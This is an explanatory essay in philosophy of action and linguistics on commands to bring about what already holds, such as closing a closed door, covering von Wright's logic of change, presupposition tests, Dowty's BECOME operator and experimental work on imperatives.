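# Commands to bring about what is already so: whether they can be obeyed, and what AI agents should do with them

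## A command to close a closed door

An already-satisfied command is a command to bring about something that is already so. The usual example is telling someone to close a door that is already closed. The person has not refused, and the door is as the speaker wants it, but it is hard to say whether the person has carried out the command, or even could. Philosophers of action, logicians and linguists have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly while studying larger questions about what commands are. Programmers face it too, because machines often receive instructions to create a folder that already exists or start a service that is already running.

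People who hear the example tend to give one of four replies. Some say the command is already satisfied, because the speaker asked for a closed door and there is one. Others say nobody can obey it, because closing a door means moving it from open to closed, and this door is already closed. A stricter listener may say the addressee has disobeyed, since the speaker told somebody to close the door and nobody did. Still others may say the speaker gave no proper command, only words in the form of one, much as a person who "sells" someone else's house has not sold anything.

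Some of these replies are compatible. A command might be satisfied but impossible to obey, if satisfaction depends on the door and obedience depends on the person. But nobody can disobey a command that was never given, so anyone who accuses the addressee of disobedience has to reject the view that the speaker gave no command.

The word "precondition" easily causes confusion in discussions of this example because people use it for two nearly opposite situations. Normally, a precondition of an action is whatever must hold for the action to be possible. A door must be open before someone can close it, so if that precondition is satisfied, the addressee can go ahead. But people also say "the precondition is already satisfied" when they mean that the result already holds and nothing remains to be done. When the door is already closed, the precondition in the normal sense is not satisfied, because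 the result already holds.

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined acts by the changes they bring about. Opening a window changes the world from one in which the window is closed to one in which it is open. If the window is already open, there is no opportunity to open it, and the obstacle is logical, so no amount of strength or skill would remove it. "One cannot open an open door," he wrote, and the same goes for closing a closed one.

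Von Wright also required that the change not come about "of itself". If a spring pulls a door open as soon as it has closed, there is no such act as opening that door. This requirement matters when a door closes after the command is given. Suppose the door is open when the speaker says "Close the door", and a draught slams it before the addressee moves. The speaker made no mistake about the door, but the addressee is now in the same position as someone who found it closed from the start. A command is already satisfied when the thing asked for is so before the addressee does anything.

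### Sentences, commands and what they take for granted

An imperative is a type of sentence, which linguists recognise by its form. English imperatives usually lack a subject ("Read this book"), while Japanese uses a special verb ending and Korean a particle at the end of the sentence (Kaufmann 2019, *Imperatives*). A command is something that a person gives to somebody, often with an imperative. But Kaufmann also describes imperatives that serve as advice to a stranger ("Take the A-train"), invitations ("Have a seat") and wishes ("Get well soon"). A speaker can also give a command without an imperative, by saying "I command you to close the door".

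In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, Vranas (2008) therefore distinguishes an imperative sentence from what it expresses, which he calls a prescription. Commands, requests and instructions are all prescriptions in his sense. If a father says "be at the airport by 3pm" at one o'clock and a mother says the same at two, their two utterances can express a single prescription.

Conversely, one utterance can express more than one prescription, which causes the trouble with the closed door. Vranas imagines barking "get out!" at someone who is already on the way out and takes no notice. The command is satisfied if it prescribes that the person get out, but not if it prescribes that the person get out because of the shout. Vranas sees no need to choose, since the words can express either prescription. "Close the door" may be just as flexible, since a speaker could mean that the door is to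 become closed, to be closed or to stay closed.

Grammar alone does not rule out asking for what is already settled. One of Kaufmann's examples is a person rushing to a friend's house and thinking "Please be there!" By then the friend is either in or out, and the thought cannot change that. Because this is a wish and does not tell the friend to do anything, the example shows that the imperative form can be used for a state that already holds, but not that a command can be.

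A command like "Close the door" involves two states of affairs. The required state is the one the command is meant to bring about, here that the door is closed. The starting state is how things are when the speaker gives the command. Normally the two differ, and the addressee's job is to change the starting state into the required one. In the basic example, the door is already closed, so they do not differ.

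The speaker presumably thinks that they do, which makes presupposition relevant here. A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted. "Anna has stopped smoking" takes for granted that Anna used to smoke. So does "Anna has not stopped smoking". The usual sign that something is presupposed, rather than simply stated, is that it is still taken for granted when the sentence is negated.

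Commands do not state anything, so they need a slightly different test, which the teaching notes *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* supply. A driver could accept the command "Drive below the speed limit!" by saying "I will drive below the speed limit", or refuse it by saying "I will not drive below the speed limit". Both replies take for granted that there is a speed limit, so the command does too. On a German motorway without a limit, neither reply is suitable. The driver would say "There is no speed limit", which the notes call a rejection of the command, meaning a denial of something it presupposes.

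By this test, "Close the door" presupposes that there is a door. It may also presuppose that the door is open, but this is less obvious. "I will not close the door" sounds like defiance when the door is open, but a person facing a closed door could say it too, as a plain statement of fact.

### Satisfaction in place of truth

"That's not true" is a nonsensical answer to "Close the window!" Kaufmann uses this exchange to show that imperatives are not true or false, and quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that an imperative has a sense, but not one for which the question of truth could arise.

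Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* traces the usual explanation to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Descriptions and commands have different directions of fit. If I say that the door is closed when it is open, my statement is mistaken and I should change my mind. If I tell you to close the door and it stays open, the mistake is in what you did and need not be in what I said, and I may remind you of the command. So we use "true" and "false" to judge descriptions against the world, but with commands we judge the conduct of the person commanded.

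Logicians and linguists have therefore looked for a counterpart for commands to the truth of statements, and the most common candidate is satisfaction. Vranas gives the example "Kiss me", which is satisfied if you kiss me and violated if you don't. Hansen credits the legal philosopher Ota Weinberger with the general principle that every imperative has a matching descriptive sentence, so that satisfying the imperative makes the sentence true and violating it makes the sentence false. The idea is still current. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, describes the content of an imperative in terms of the conditions under which it is realized.

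The notion of satisfaction does not settle the matter of the closed door, because it does not determine which descriptive sentence to check. "The door is closed" is true before anyone moves, while "The addressee closes the door" is false and will remain false unless somebody opens the door first. People who disagreed about the closed door can therefore still disagree about which sentence belongs to the command.

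Hofstadter and McKinsey, in *On the Logic of Imperatives* (1939), divided imperatives into fiats, which do not mention anyone who is to carry them out, and directives, which do. "Let there be light!" is a fiat, and "Henry, don't forget to stop at the grocery!" is a directive. The natural descriptive sentence for the fiat "Let the door be closed!" is "The door is closed", and a draught can satisfy it as well as a person can. "Close the door", said to somebody, is a directive. It is uncertain whether this command requires the addressee's own action, or whether the speaker mentions the addressee only to show whose job it is if there is a job to do. Hansen's account of direction of fit favours the first reading, since it treats "right" and "wrong" as qualities of acts. If the door is already closed, there is no act of closing to judge as right or wrong.

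### Three cases that look similar

"Square the circle" is a command to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that no such construction exists. As with the command to close a closed door, the addressee cannot do what the speaker says. But anyone could have closed the door a minute ago, when it was open, whereas nobody could square the circle from any starting state. The door is also already in the required state, while the required square has not been constructed. Vranas counts commands that nothing could satisfy, such as "let 2+2 be 5", as genuine prescriptions, along with commands that nothing could violate, such as "let 2+2 be 4". The second kind is closer to the command to close a closed door, but differs from it because a closed door can come open again.

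A speaker might also say "Close the door" in a room that has only an open archway. The command presupposes a door that doesn't exist. This case is harder to distinguish from the closed door, because the natural replies, "There is no door" and "It's already closed", both correct the speaker and explain why the addressee isn't moving. The cases differ in whether the speaker already has what they wanted. If they wanted to keep out the cold, the archway still lets it in, whereas the closed door already keeps it out and the speaker just doesn't know it's closed.

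Conditional commands come closest. "If it rains, close the window" requires nothing of the addressee on a dry day, and nobody would call doing nothing then disobedience. Such commands are useful because we often want what we prescribe to depend on how things are, as Fine observes in *Compliance and Command III*. Vranas would call the command "avoided" on the dry day, meaning that it is neither satisfied nor violated.

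One could treat every command to close something as conditional in this way, with "if it is open" left unsaid. Von Wright comes close to this in *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of the same book, where he defines a condition of application as anything that must be true for there to be an opportunity to do the commanded act. An order to shut a window has the condition that the window is open, which the hearer can work out from the order itself. An order to shut the window if it starts raining has a further condition, which the speaker has to state. On this view, a condition of application fails both when the window is already closed and when it doesn't rain.

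A command to close a closed door is only partly like "If it rains, close the window" on a dry day. The door is already as the speaker wanted it, whereas the window may be open, and the speaker does not mind. The speakers' beliefs also differ. People say "if it rains" because they do not know whether it will, but someone who says "Close the door" when it is already closed usually thinks, mistakenly, that it is open.

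### What depends on the answer

The question matters most obviously for blame. In *Norms and Existence*, a later chapter of the book, von Wright discusses an officer who orders a soldier to swim across a river. The soldier refuses, saying that he cannot swim that far. If he can prove it, von Wright argues, a court martial cannot punish him for disobeying the order, because there is "'room' for disobedience only where obedience is possible". It might punish him for something else, such as answering the officer rudely or failing to learn to swim during his training. Von Wright notices that we want to say both that nobody could have commanded the soldier to do what he could not do and that the officer obviously required something of him.

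The closed door produces much the same pair of inclinations, but the argument does not carry over unchanged, because the soldier lacks an ability, while the person at the door knows how to close doors and lacks only the opportunity. When von Wright says that a command presupposes that its addressee can do what it requires, he means general ability, not success on the particular occasion. Otherwise, anyone who tried to carry out an order and failed would never have received one. So his principle gives no reason to think that the speaker at the closed door failed to give a command. The addressee would be free of blame under his remark about room for disobedience, provided that a missing opportunity counts in the same way as a missing ability.

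The same issue arises over whether someone deserves credit for obeying. Suppose a parent promises a child a biscuit for doing as she is told, and then tells her to close a door that is already closed. If the parent asked only that the door be closed, the child has a fair claim to the biscuit. If the parent asked her to do something, she has not done it, although it seems unfair that she should lose the biscuit because the door was already closed.

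The third thing at stake is what the speaker goes on to believe. According to the notes on presupposition, what a question or command takes for granted can become accepted in the conversation unless somebody objects. If a parent asks "Where did you hide the cookies you stole?" and the child merely answers or stays silent, the theft is then treated as established.

The same can happen with a door. Suppose a bank manager calls the night guard and says "Close the vault door", and the guard finds it already closed. If he says "Done", the manager will conclude that the vault was open all evening, and may spend the next morning questioning whoever was last inside. If he says "I can't", the manager will think it is still open.

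## What the command asks for when paraphrased with become, be or stay

The night guard has trouble answering partly because "Close the vault door" can mean at least three things. On the change reading, "make it become closed", the manager wants the door to go from open to closed. On the state reading, "let it be closed", the manager wants the door closed and doesn't care whether that happens now or happened hours ago. On the keeping reading, "see that it stays closed", the manager wants the door to remain closed for the rest of the night.

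On the change reading, the door has to become closed, which is possible only if it is open. On the state reading, it only has to be closed, so it may be closed already. A door can stay closed only if it is already closed. So a guard in front of a closed vault cannot carry out the command on the change reading, although on the state reading the manager already has what they wanted.

### Four changes and eight acts

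Von Wright devised a notation for stating these differences exactly. In *Preliminaries on Logic. The Logic of Change*, the second chapter of *Norm and Action*, he treats an event as a pair of states on two successive occasions. He uses p for a sentence describing a state, ¬p for its negation, and pTq for a change from a state in which p holds to one in which q holds. In a later essay, *'And Next'* (1965), he reads pTq as "p and next q".

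Let p mean that a certain window is closed. From one moment to the next, there are four possibilities:

- ¬pTp: the window closes
- pTp: it stays closed
- pT¬p: it opens
- ¬pT¬p: it stays open

Von Wright calls all four "changes", though he admits that nothing changes in two of them. *'And Next'* contains a proof that exactly one of the four must happen. If p holds now, either q or ¬q will hold next, so p is equivalent to (pTq) ∨ (pT¬q), where ∨ means "or". Likewise, ¬p is equivalent to (¬pTq) ∨ (¬pT¬q). Since either p or ¬p holds now, one of these four combinations must occur, and replacing q with p gives the four changes in the list. No two can occur together. If pTp and pT¬p both happened, for example, the window would next be both closed and not closed.

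The change reading of "Close the window" corresponds to ¬pTp and the keeping reading to pTp. For the state reading, von Wright gives the formula (p ∨ ¬p)Tp, which is true if p holds on the later occasion, whatever held on the earlier one. It is equivalent to (pTp) ∨ (¬pTp), so a window satisfies the state reading if it stays closed or if it closes. So a window that is closed when the speaker gives the command but blows open a second later does not satisfy it.

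These formulas do not mention anyone who acts. Von Wright therefore adds d for doing and f for forbearing, so that d(¬pTp) is the act of closing the window and f(¬pTp) is forbearing to close it. In *Act and Ability* he defines forbearing as not doing something that one can do. Someone standing next to a closed window does not close it, but does not forbear to close it either. Each of the four changes has one act and one forbearance, and *The Logic of Action*, the fourth chapter, lists all eight for a single window:

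| The window now | If nobody interferes | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | It stays open | Close it, d(¬pTp) | Leave it open, f(¬pTp) |
| Open | It closes | Keep it open, d(¬pT¬p) | Let it close, f(¬pT¬p) |
| Closed | It stays closed | Open it, d(pT¬p) | Leave it closed, f(pT¬p) |
| Closed | It opens | Keep it closed, d(pTp) | Let it open, f(pTp) |

A person can close the window only in the top row. If the window is closed and will stay closed, the person can only open it or leave it closed. They cannot keep it closed, because von Wright counts an act as keeping only if the state would otherwise end. A guard at a sound vault door is leaving it closed, and would be keeping it closed only if the door tended to swing open. In ordinary speech, "See that it stays closed" covers both leaving and keeping.

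On the state reading, somebody who is able to operate the window can always comply, however they find it, because every row contains exactly one option that ends with the window closed: close it, let it close, leave it closed or keep it closed. Von Wright adds the condition about ability because a child may have learnt to open a window but not to close it. Such a child neither closes an open window nor forbears to close it.

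The right verb for a command can depend on what would happen if the addressee did nothing. In *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright considers the command to close the door but leave the window open. If the window would close on its own, a speaker who wanted the same result would have to say "close the door and keep the window open", and the addressee would have to do more.

Sometimes the aims differ too. *Imperative change and obligation to do* (Žarnić 2003) quotes a 1999 passage in which von Wright points out that someone may have a duty to close an open window but be forbidden to stop a closed one from opening. For example, a caretaker has to close the smoke vent in a stairwell after each test, but must not hold it shut when the fire alarm opens it. An instruction to close the vent would be fine on the change reading but dangerous on the keeping reading.

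Žarnić also argues that imperatives in natural language have only two basic forms, one for producing a state that is absent and one for maintaining a state that is present. On this view, each imperative includes a description of the starting state. Žarnić suggests that people whose duties depend on a starting state they don't know also have a duty to find out what it is. The two forms fit "Close the door" and "Keep the door closed" well, but neither fits a command that applies whatever the starting state is, as "Be quiet" seems to.

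### What BECOME adds to a comparison of two moments

The formula ¬pTp compares the window at two moments and leaves out everything in between. The linguist David Dowty started from much the same idea in his book *Word Meaning and Montague Grammar* (1979), which analyses verbs like "close" with the operator BECOME. McNally's *Change of state* (2022) gives Dowty's first definition, on which BECOME(φ) is true at a time t if and only if the sentence φ is true at t and false at the moment before.

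Dowty found problems with this definition and replaced it with one that uses stretches of time. BECOME(φ) is true of an interval I if and only if:

1. φ is false during some interval that contains the beginning of I, and
2. φ is true during some interval that contains the end of I.

These two conditions allow intervals that are far too long. A cat's whole life plus the month after its death would count as an interval in which it died. McNally therefore lists a third condition, that no shorter interval within I also meets the first two. But Bierwisch (2004), in *BECOME and its Presuppositions*, reports that Dowty decided against it. If every sentence must be either true or false at every moment, the third condition makes all changes instantaneous. Dowty preferred to rely on common sense to pick out a suitably short interval, and to accept that φ may be neither true nor false for part of it.

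This allows for changes that take time. Bierwisch's example is a drying towel, which for a while is less wet than it was but not yet dry. Similarly, a vault door may take half a minute to swing shut. If the manager says "Close the vault door" during that half minute, the required state does not hold yet, but the door has already begun to close.

BECOME can also combine with other operators. Doors sometimes close without anybody closing them, so the verb in "Close the door" has to include something about the person. Bierwisch analyses the verb in "Fred opened the shop" as meaning that Fred did something that caused the shop to become open. The matching analysis of "y closes x" is:

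CAUSE(ACT(y), BECOME(CLOSED(x)))

Bierwisch builds "keep" from the same parts with two negations. To keep a door closed is to do something that causes it not to become not closed:

CAUSE(ACT(y), ¬BECOME(¬CLOSED(x)))

These formulas explain why "close" and "keep closed" need opposite starting states. Something can become closed only if it is not closed, and it can become not closed only if it is closed. Bierwisch also regards the starting state as presupposed, which needs separate evidence. The adjective "closed" contains no BECOME, so the state reading needs neither starting state.

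The person's act and the change it causes can also happen at different times. Bierwisch imagines that Fred opens a security door by pressing a button that releases it three minutes later. Suppose the guard's vault has a similar button for closing, and the manager calls one minute after the guard pressed it. The door is still open, so "It's already closed" would be false, but the guard has nothing left to do. This situation belongs in the second row of the table, where the door is open but about to close.

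Bierwisch observes that the two hours in "The shop closed for two hours" measure how long the shop was shut, not how long it took to close. "Close the shop for two hours" therefore asks for a change and then for the shop to stay closed for that period. If the shop is already shut for lunch, the shopkeeper cannot close it but still needs to know when the two hours begin.

### Commands about the addressee's own condition

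"Be quiet!" can mean either "stay quiet" or "become quiet", as Figueroa noted in *_bees_* (1997), a post to a linguists' mailing list. Similarly, "Be here!" usually means "Come here", but it can also mean "Don't move".

These could be two meanings of the phrase, or a single meaning that requires different things of different people. Work on adverbs gives some support for the single meaning. Smith et al. (2023) describe an operation, Inchoative Shift, that turns a word for a state into a word for the event of that state beginning. They argue that it happens only as a last resort, when something else in the sentence requires an event, and their main case is adverbs of rate such as "quickly". If commands follow the same rule, "Be ready quickly" asks for a change because of "quickly", but nothing in "Be quiet" forces the shift. "Be quiet" would then ask only for quiet, and a noisy person would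 have to change because they couldn't be quiet otherwise.

This also explains why "Become quiet" does not apply to someone silent, who would first have to make a noise. When a teacher says "Be quiet" to a whole class, the pupils who were already silent can comply by not starting to talk. If the teacher says "Stop talking", those pupils may reasonably feel that the teacher didn't mean them. German has separate verbs for being silent ("schweigen") and falling silent ("verstummen"). As Bierwisch notes, "Eva verstummte" ("Eva fell silent") presupposes that Eva had been speaking.

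Von Wright's treatment of "Smoking prohibited" in *The Analysis of Norms* follows the same pattern. Smoking is an activity, something that goes on, whereas lighting a cigarette and putting one out are acts. He translates the prohibition into two rules about acts. People who are smoking must stop, and people who are not smoking must not start. "If the dog barks, don't run" likewise means that anyone who is running must stop and everyone else must not start.

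Von Wright leaves it open whether every rule about an activity can be translated in this way. "Run!" at least seems to allow it, since someone standing still has to start and someone already running has to carry on. So people can sensibly shout "Run!" at a runner, though "Start running!" would be strange.

A command can also concern a later period. *Modification of stative predicates* (Ernst 2026) discusses "be quiet in the car" as an expression for a state. If a parent says this to a silent child before they leave the house, the child's present silence is irrelevant, because the command concerns the car ride, which hasn't begun.

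"Wake up" is a command to change, and Bierwisch lists "Max is awake" and "Max wakes up" among his examples of the difference that BECOME makes. But a sleeping person cannot understand the command. The sound of the speaker's voice usually wakes them, and by the time they understand the command, it has already been satisfied. "Stay awake" does not have this problem because it is addressed to someone who can already hear and think about it.

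"Be honest" raises a different difficulty. Geoffrey Nathan, whose message Figueroa was answering, argued that "be good" is not really a phrase for a state, which is why people can use it in commands and in the progressive, as in "She is being good". "Be honest" seems to work the same way, since it usually means something like "give me an honest answer". Someone who has always been honest can do that, and a habitual liar can do it without becoming an honest person. "Become honest" is a poor paraphrase because it not only adds a starting state but also makes the command about the addressee's character, which would insult anyone who was already honest.

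### Commands for states and commands for events

"Have the file saved by noon" is naturally understood as a command for a state. The file has to be saved at noon, whether the addressee saved it or the program did so automatically. "Send the invoice" and "Run the backup" are commands for events, and for these it is harder to say whether "It's already done" is an adequate reply.

One reason is that some events can happen again and others cannot. In *Preliminaries on Logic. The Logic of Change*, von Wright contrasts Brutus killing Caesar, which could happen only once, with Brutus kissing Caesar, which could happen many times. Sending an invoice can also be repeated, so a clerk who has already sent one could still carry out the command by sending another. Whether that is a good idea depends on why the manager asked. A second invoice may lead the customer to pay twice, but if the first one got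 lost, the manager wants a second.

Such commands can't always be paraphrased as commands for states. "Send the invoice" could mean "Make it true that somebody has sent the invoice", which would already be satisfied if anyone had sent it. But the same paraphrase fails for "Run the backup". Somebody has already run the backup, perhaps years ago, and no technician would say "already done" for that reason. The speaker wants a backup from a particular period, such as tonight or since the last changes to the files.

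Von Wright allows for this by treating the occasion as a component of a prescription. His example in *The Analysis of Norms* is a stranger who has to report to the police within a week of arriving in a country, on any day he chooses. Suppose he goes on the first day, and on the third day a hotel clerk tells him to report to the police. He has already done what the rule requires. If the rule were to report every week, his visit would count only for the first week.

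Even an event at the right time may not give the speaker what they wanted. *Act and Ability* distinguishes the result of an act, which must occur for it to count as that act, from its consequences, which the act only causes. An open window is the result of opening it, and a cooler room may be a consequence. When a clerk emails an invoice, the customer's payment is a consequence. If the email lands in a spam folder, "I've already sent it" is true, but the manager still hasn't been paid.

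A small change of wording can also turn a command that might already be satisfied into one that is not. Bierwisch points out that "Max wiped the table, although it was clean" is acceptable, but "Max wiped the table clean, although it was clean" is not. A waiter can therefore carry out "Wipe the tables" when the tables are already spotless, and a restaurant owner may want that done between customers. "Wipe the tables clean" would already be satisfied in that case, at least on the state reading.

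Comparisons have a similar effect. Bierwisch distinguishes a heap becoming six feet high, which ends in a definite state, from a heap becoming higher and higher, which does not. The command "Make the heap six feet high" may already be satisfied when the speaker gives it, but "Make the heap higher" cannot be if the speaker means higher than it is now, because the heap must then exceed its height at the time of the command.

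### Whether "become" belongs to the command or the verb

The "become" in the paraphrase of "Close the door" comes from the verb "close" rather than from the imperative form. The statement "Anna closed the door" has the same verb, and it is just as inappropriate as the command if the door was closed all along. "Leave the door closed" is also a command, but it requires the door to be closed already.

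On one theory, the imperative form does add something similar. *What can you do?* (Mastop 2005) attributes to the philosopher Colin McGinn the proposal that "Go home" means "Make it the case that you go home". If "make it the case" implies a change, then every command would ask for one. Mastop objects that going home is different from making it the case that one goes home. He also points out that somebody can make it the case that James has a cat, although no imperative directly commands that state. He thinks it would be simpler to say that people fulfil "Go home" by going home. By the same reasoning, they fulfil "Close the door" by closing it, and "become" enters the paraphrase only because of what "close" means.

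The paraphrase is imperfect even as an account of verbs. To melt is to become liquid from being solid, as Bierwisch notes, so steam that condenses into water becomes liquid without melting. Pedersen (2014) argues in *Inchoative verbs and adverbial modification* that the traditional analysis with BECOME faces insurmountable problems, including that it predicts ambiguities with adverbs that do not exist. According to McNally, however, Dowty did not need verbs to be literally composed of CAUSE and BECOME, only to entail sentences containing BECOME. As long as "Anna closed the door" entails that the door became closed, nobody can close a closed door, whatever the correct analysis of the verb.

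But the meaning of the verb does not settle what the speaker wants. Suppose someone told to shut an open door does so, then opens it again a second later. The door did become closed, and von Wright requires only that the result of an act last "at least for a short time". Most speakers would still complain, because they wanted the door to stay closed for a while.

Suppose the door is already closed, and the addressee opens it in order to close it. In von Wright's notation this is pT(¬pTp), meaning closed, then open, then closed, and it includes the change that "close" describes. If the manager wanted that change for its own sake, the guard at the closed vault ought to open it and close it again. Normally that would be absurd, which suggests that people who say "Close the door" usually want the door to be closed, and choose a verb of change because they think it is open. But an engineer who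 says "Close it" to test a fire door wants to see it close, and if it is already closed, will want somebody to open it first.

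## Whether the command presupposes that the state is absent

Someone who says "Close the door" normally believes that the door is open, and a hearer with their back to the door will infer that it is. This assumption could come from the verb "close", in which case "Anna closed the door" should also imply that the door had been open. It could come from the imperative form, in which case "Be quiet" should imply that the hearer is making noise. Or it could come from the act of commanding, since there is usually no point in telling people to bring about what is already so. The source and strength of the assumption matter because, on one view, a speaker who wrongly assumes the door is open has not given a command at all.

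### What the verb takes for granted

"Anna didn't close the door" normally suggests that the door was open, and so does the question "Did Anna close the door?" Similarly, "Anna didn't open the door" suggests that it was closed. Only the suggestion about the starting state remains under negation, since nobody concludes from "Anna didn't close the door" that the door ended up closed.

Another test, which the linguist Kai von Fintel made popular, uses the objection "Hey, wait a minute". Listeners can use it to challenge something the speaker took for granted, but it sounds odd as a challenge to the main point. After "Anna closed the door", a listener might say "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it was open", but hardly "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it was closed now". By this test too, the sentence presupposes that the door was open. The test is less useful for commands. "Hey, wait a minute,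 it isn't open" is a good reply to "Close the door", but so is "Hey, wait a minute, my hands are full", even though "close" does not presuppose free hands.

These tests suggest a firm presupposition, but people can also say "She didn't close it, it was already closed" without contradiction. "She closed it, although it was already closed" is a contradiction. So "She closed it" entails that the door was open, meaning that the sentence cannot be true unless it was. "She didn't close it" only suggests that the door was open, and the speaker can take the suggestion back.

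Simons's *On the Conversational Basis of Some Presuppositions* shows that the suggestion also disappears when the speaker obviously doesn't know the starting state. If you meet someone for the first time, notice them chewing a pencil and ask whether they have recently stopped smoking, they won't think you are assuming that they smoked. The suggestion remains with words like "again". If you ask a slight acquaintance in a video shop whether she is renting "Manhattan" again, she will think you believe she has rented it before, even though you know nothing about her habits.

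Requests seem to follow the same pattern. "I don't know if I left the back door open, but could you close it?" is reasonable, and the hearer understands that they need to close it only if it is open. "I don't know if this door has ever been closed, but could you close it again?" makes no sense.

In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) measured how often such assumptions survive negation. They took sentences from a large collection of American English, along with the two sentences before each one. For each sentence, they wrote a negated version and a statement of what the sentence supposedly presupposed. Five people then rated how likely the statement was to be true, from 0 ("impossible") to 100 ("certain"). The researchers converted each rating into one of three labels, depending on whether the statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority's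 label.

For verbs of change, a group that included "open", "close" and "shut", negation left the label the same in 73.0% of examples. In 21.0%, the statement followed from the original sentence but not from the negated one, and in 6.0% it was the other way round. With words like "both", which presuppose a specific number of things, the statement stopped following in only 2.5%. The 21.0% may slightly exaggerate the difference, because the average rating had to be above about 93.5 to count as "follows", so a drop from 95 to 90 could change a label. Even so, the assumption about the starting state is clearly easier to lose than the one that comes with "both".

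Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, explain this by denying that the verb's meaning includes a presupposition at all. In their view, the starting state is a precondition of the event, something without which the event could not exist. Nobody can leave Delaware without having been there. They offer two tests for preconditions, and an open door passes both:

- "The door was open, which is part of what allowed Anna to close it" is true, while "The door ended up closed, which is part of what allowed Anna to close it" is false.
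- "If the door had not been open, Anna could not have closed it" is true, while "If the door had not ended up closed, Anna could not have closed it" is false in the intended sense, since the door's ending up closed is not what made closing it possible.

People know this because they know about doors, not because of a special rule about the word "close". That would explain why other expressions with the same meaning carry the same assumption. Simons notes that "Jane didn't leave the house" and "Jane didn't go out of the house" both suggest that Jane was inside. It also fits von Wright's view that someone can't close a closed door because they lack the opportunity. A hearer would expect the speaker to have considered whether the opportunity existed, and so would assume the door was open unless something indicated otherwise.

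Surviving negation is not enough to show that something is a presupposition in the strict sense, because many expressions pass this test without having the other standard properties of presuppositions (Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues, 2010, *What projects and why*). The safest conclusion about "close" is that closing something entails that it was open, and that speakers who use the verb normally assume the thing is open.

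### What the imperative form adds

Kaufmann has proposed that imperatives presuppose uncertainty. As Roberts states this "epistemic uncertainty condition" in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, the speaker must consider it possible both that what they command will come about and that it won't. The condition concerns the speaker's beliefs about the future, so someone who says "Close the door", wrongly thinking it is open, meets the condition because, as far as they know, the addressee may close it or leave it open.

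A speaker who says "Close the door" while knowing that it is closed, and expecting it to stay closed, does not meet the condition. On the change reading ("make it become closed"), they know that the addressee will not close it, unless the addressee opens it first. On the state reading ("let it be closed"), they know that it will be closed anyway. "Keep the door closed" can meet the condition, because a door that is closed now may come open later. So meeting the condition does not require assuming that the required state is absent.

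Roberts doubts that imperatives need a special rule to impose the uncertainty condition. People usually give directions to help settle what somebody should do, and a direction that could make no difference does not help. On this view, the condition follows from the general expectation that speakers will say something relevant.

In the later theory on which imperatives have conditions of realization, Roberts makes the reference to the future explicit. An imperative picks out a set of "applicable circumstances", the future circumstances in which the addressee can do what the speaker says and in which doing it would serve the addressee's goals better than not doing it. These goals include any that the addressee has adopted by accepting a direction. If P is the thing to be done, the content of the imperative is roughly:

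applicable circumstances ⊆ circumstances in which the addressee comes to do P in good time

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the goal has already been achieved, doing P would not serve it, so the circumstances are not applicable. If the door is closed and stays closed, there may be no applicable circumstances. The first set would then be empty, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, the formula would hold whatever the addressee does.

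That seems right for a person who leaves a closed door alone. But the formula also holds if the door is jammed open, because the addressee cannot do P then either. It therefore does not distinguish having what one wanted from being unable to get it. Roberts mentions both possibilities in a separate rule, which removes a goal from the addressee's plans once it has been realized or turns out to be impracticable.

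The rule also removes a goal if its purpose has been achieved another way. In one of Roberts's examples, a mother tells her child to visit Aunt Agatha in Nebraska so that Agatha will have company. The child buys Agatha a plane ticket to Chicago instead, and can then drop the goal of going to Nebraska. By the same reasoning, a person told to close a door to keep out the cold could drop that goal if a draught closed the door first.

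Another example involves something that cannot happen twice. Roberts judges "If you were given the candy before John ate it, eat it!" to be unacceptable, because John has already eaten the candy and the addressee cannot sensibly plan to eat it. The sentence itself makes it obvious that the event is over. "Close the door" doesn't indicate whether the door is already closed, so it sounds normal until someone sees that it is.

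Keshet and Medeiros (2019), in *Imperatives Under Coordination*, tested whether people accept imperatives about what is already settled. In one scenario, a mother who is out to dinner phones her teenage son, who was watching television when she left. Participants read either "Still be watching TV right now and you're grounded" or "You're still watching TV right now and you're grounded". They rated how natural it was on a five-point scale, and the imperative version scored about a point lower. When the mother spoke before leaving, and "right now" became "when we get back", the two versions differed by less than a tenth of a point.

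The analysis covered 552 ratings from 69 people across eight scenarios of this kind. Overall, imperatives about the present were rated an estimated 0.456 points lower than the matching statements, so the gap in the television example is larger than usual. Imperatives about the future were rated significantly higher than those about the present, while ratings of the statements did not differ significantly between present and future.

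The mother does not know whether her son is still watching, but her imperative is still unacceptable, so the speaker's ignorance is not enough to make an imperative acceptable. Keshet and Medeiros argue that the addressee must also be able to find some instruction in it. By the time the son hears "right now", he can no longer change what he is doing at that moment. They contrast this with a bank robber who warns another, "Be on even one frame of the surveillance tape", and the police will give chase at once. The tape has already been recorded, but the warning is acceptable because it still gives the other robber a reason to leave town.

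The survey used threats joined by "and" rather than plain commands, so it is only indirect evidence about "Close the door". Keshet and Medeiros give a plain example, "Already be in bed!", which they judge much worse than "Be in bed by midnight!" Both results suggest that a command must leave the addressee something to do or avoid in the future, but not that the required state must be absent when the speaker gives the command.

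### Wishes and reproaches

Some imperatives don't seem to presuppose that the required state is absent. Someone who says "Please be home already" hopes that a friend is in, without assuming that the friend is out. The speaker doesn't know, and would stop wishing on seeing the friend through the window. Kaufmann gives the example "Please don't have broken another vase!", which concerns something that has or hasn't happened already.

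Condoravdi and Lauer (2012) argue in *Imperatives: meaning and illocutionary force* that people use imperatives as wishes precisely when they take it for granted that the addressee can do nothing about the matter. One of their examples is someone on the way to a blind date who thinks "Be blond!" Greek does not allow this use of imperatives.

Kaufmann points out that we do not report wishes as commands, which counts against the view that they are really commands to people who cannot hear or obey them. If I think "Please be in that room!" about someone, it would be wrong to say that I ordered him to be there. "Already be in bed!" is a bad command, but a parent driving home could easily think "Please already be in bed". The difference is whether the speaker is trying to get somebody to act.

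Dutch has imperatives about the past which do presuppose that something is absent. "Was toch thuisgebleven" means roughly "You should have stayed at home", and a speaker uses it to reproach someone who went out. Mastop considers the objection that these are wishes rather than imperatives. Some similar sentences are wishes, such as those with the particle "maar", which can also be about a third person. But a sentence with "toch" has to be addressed to the person who made the choice, and it implies that they could have known better.

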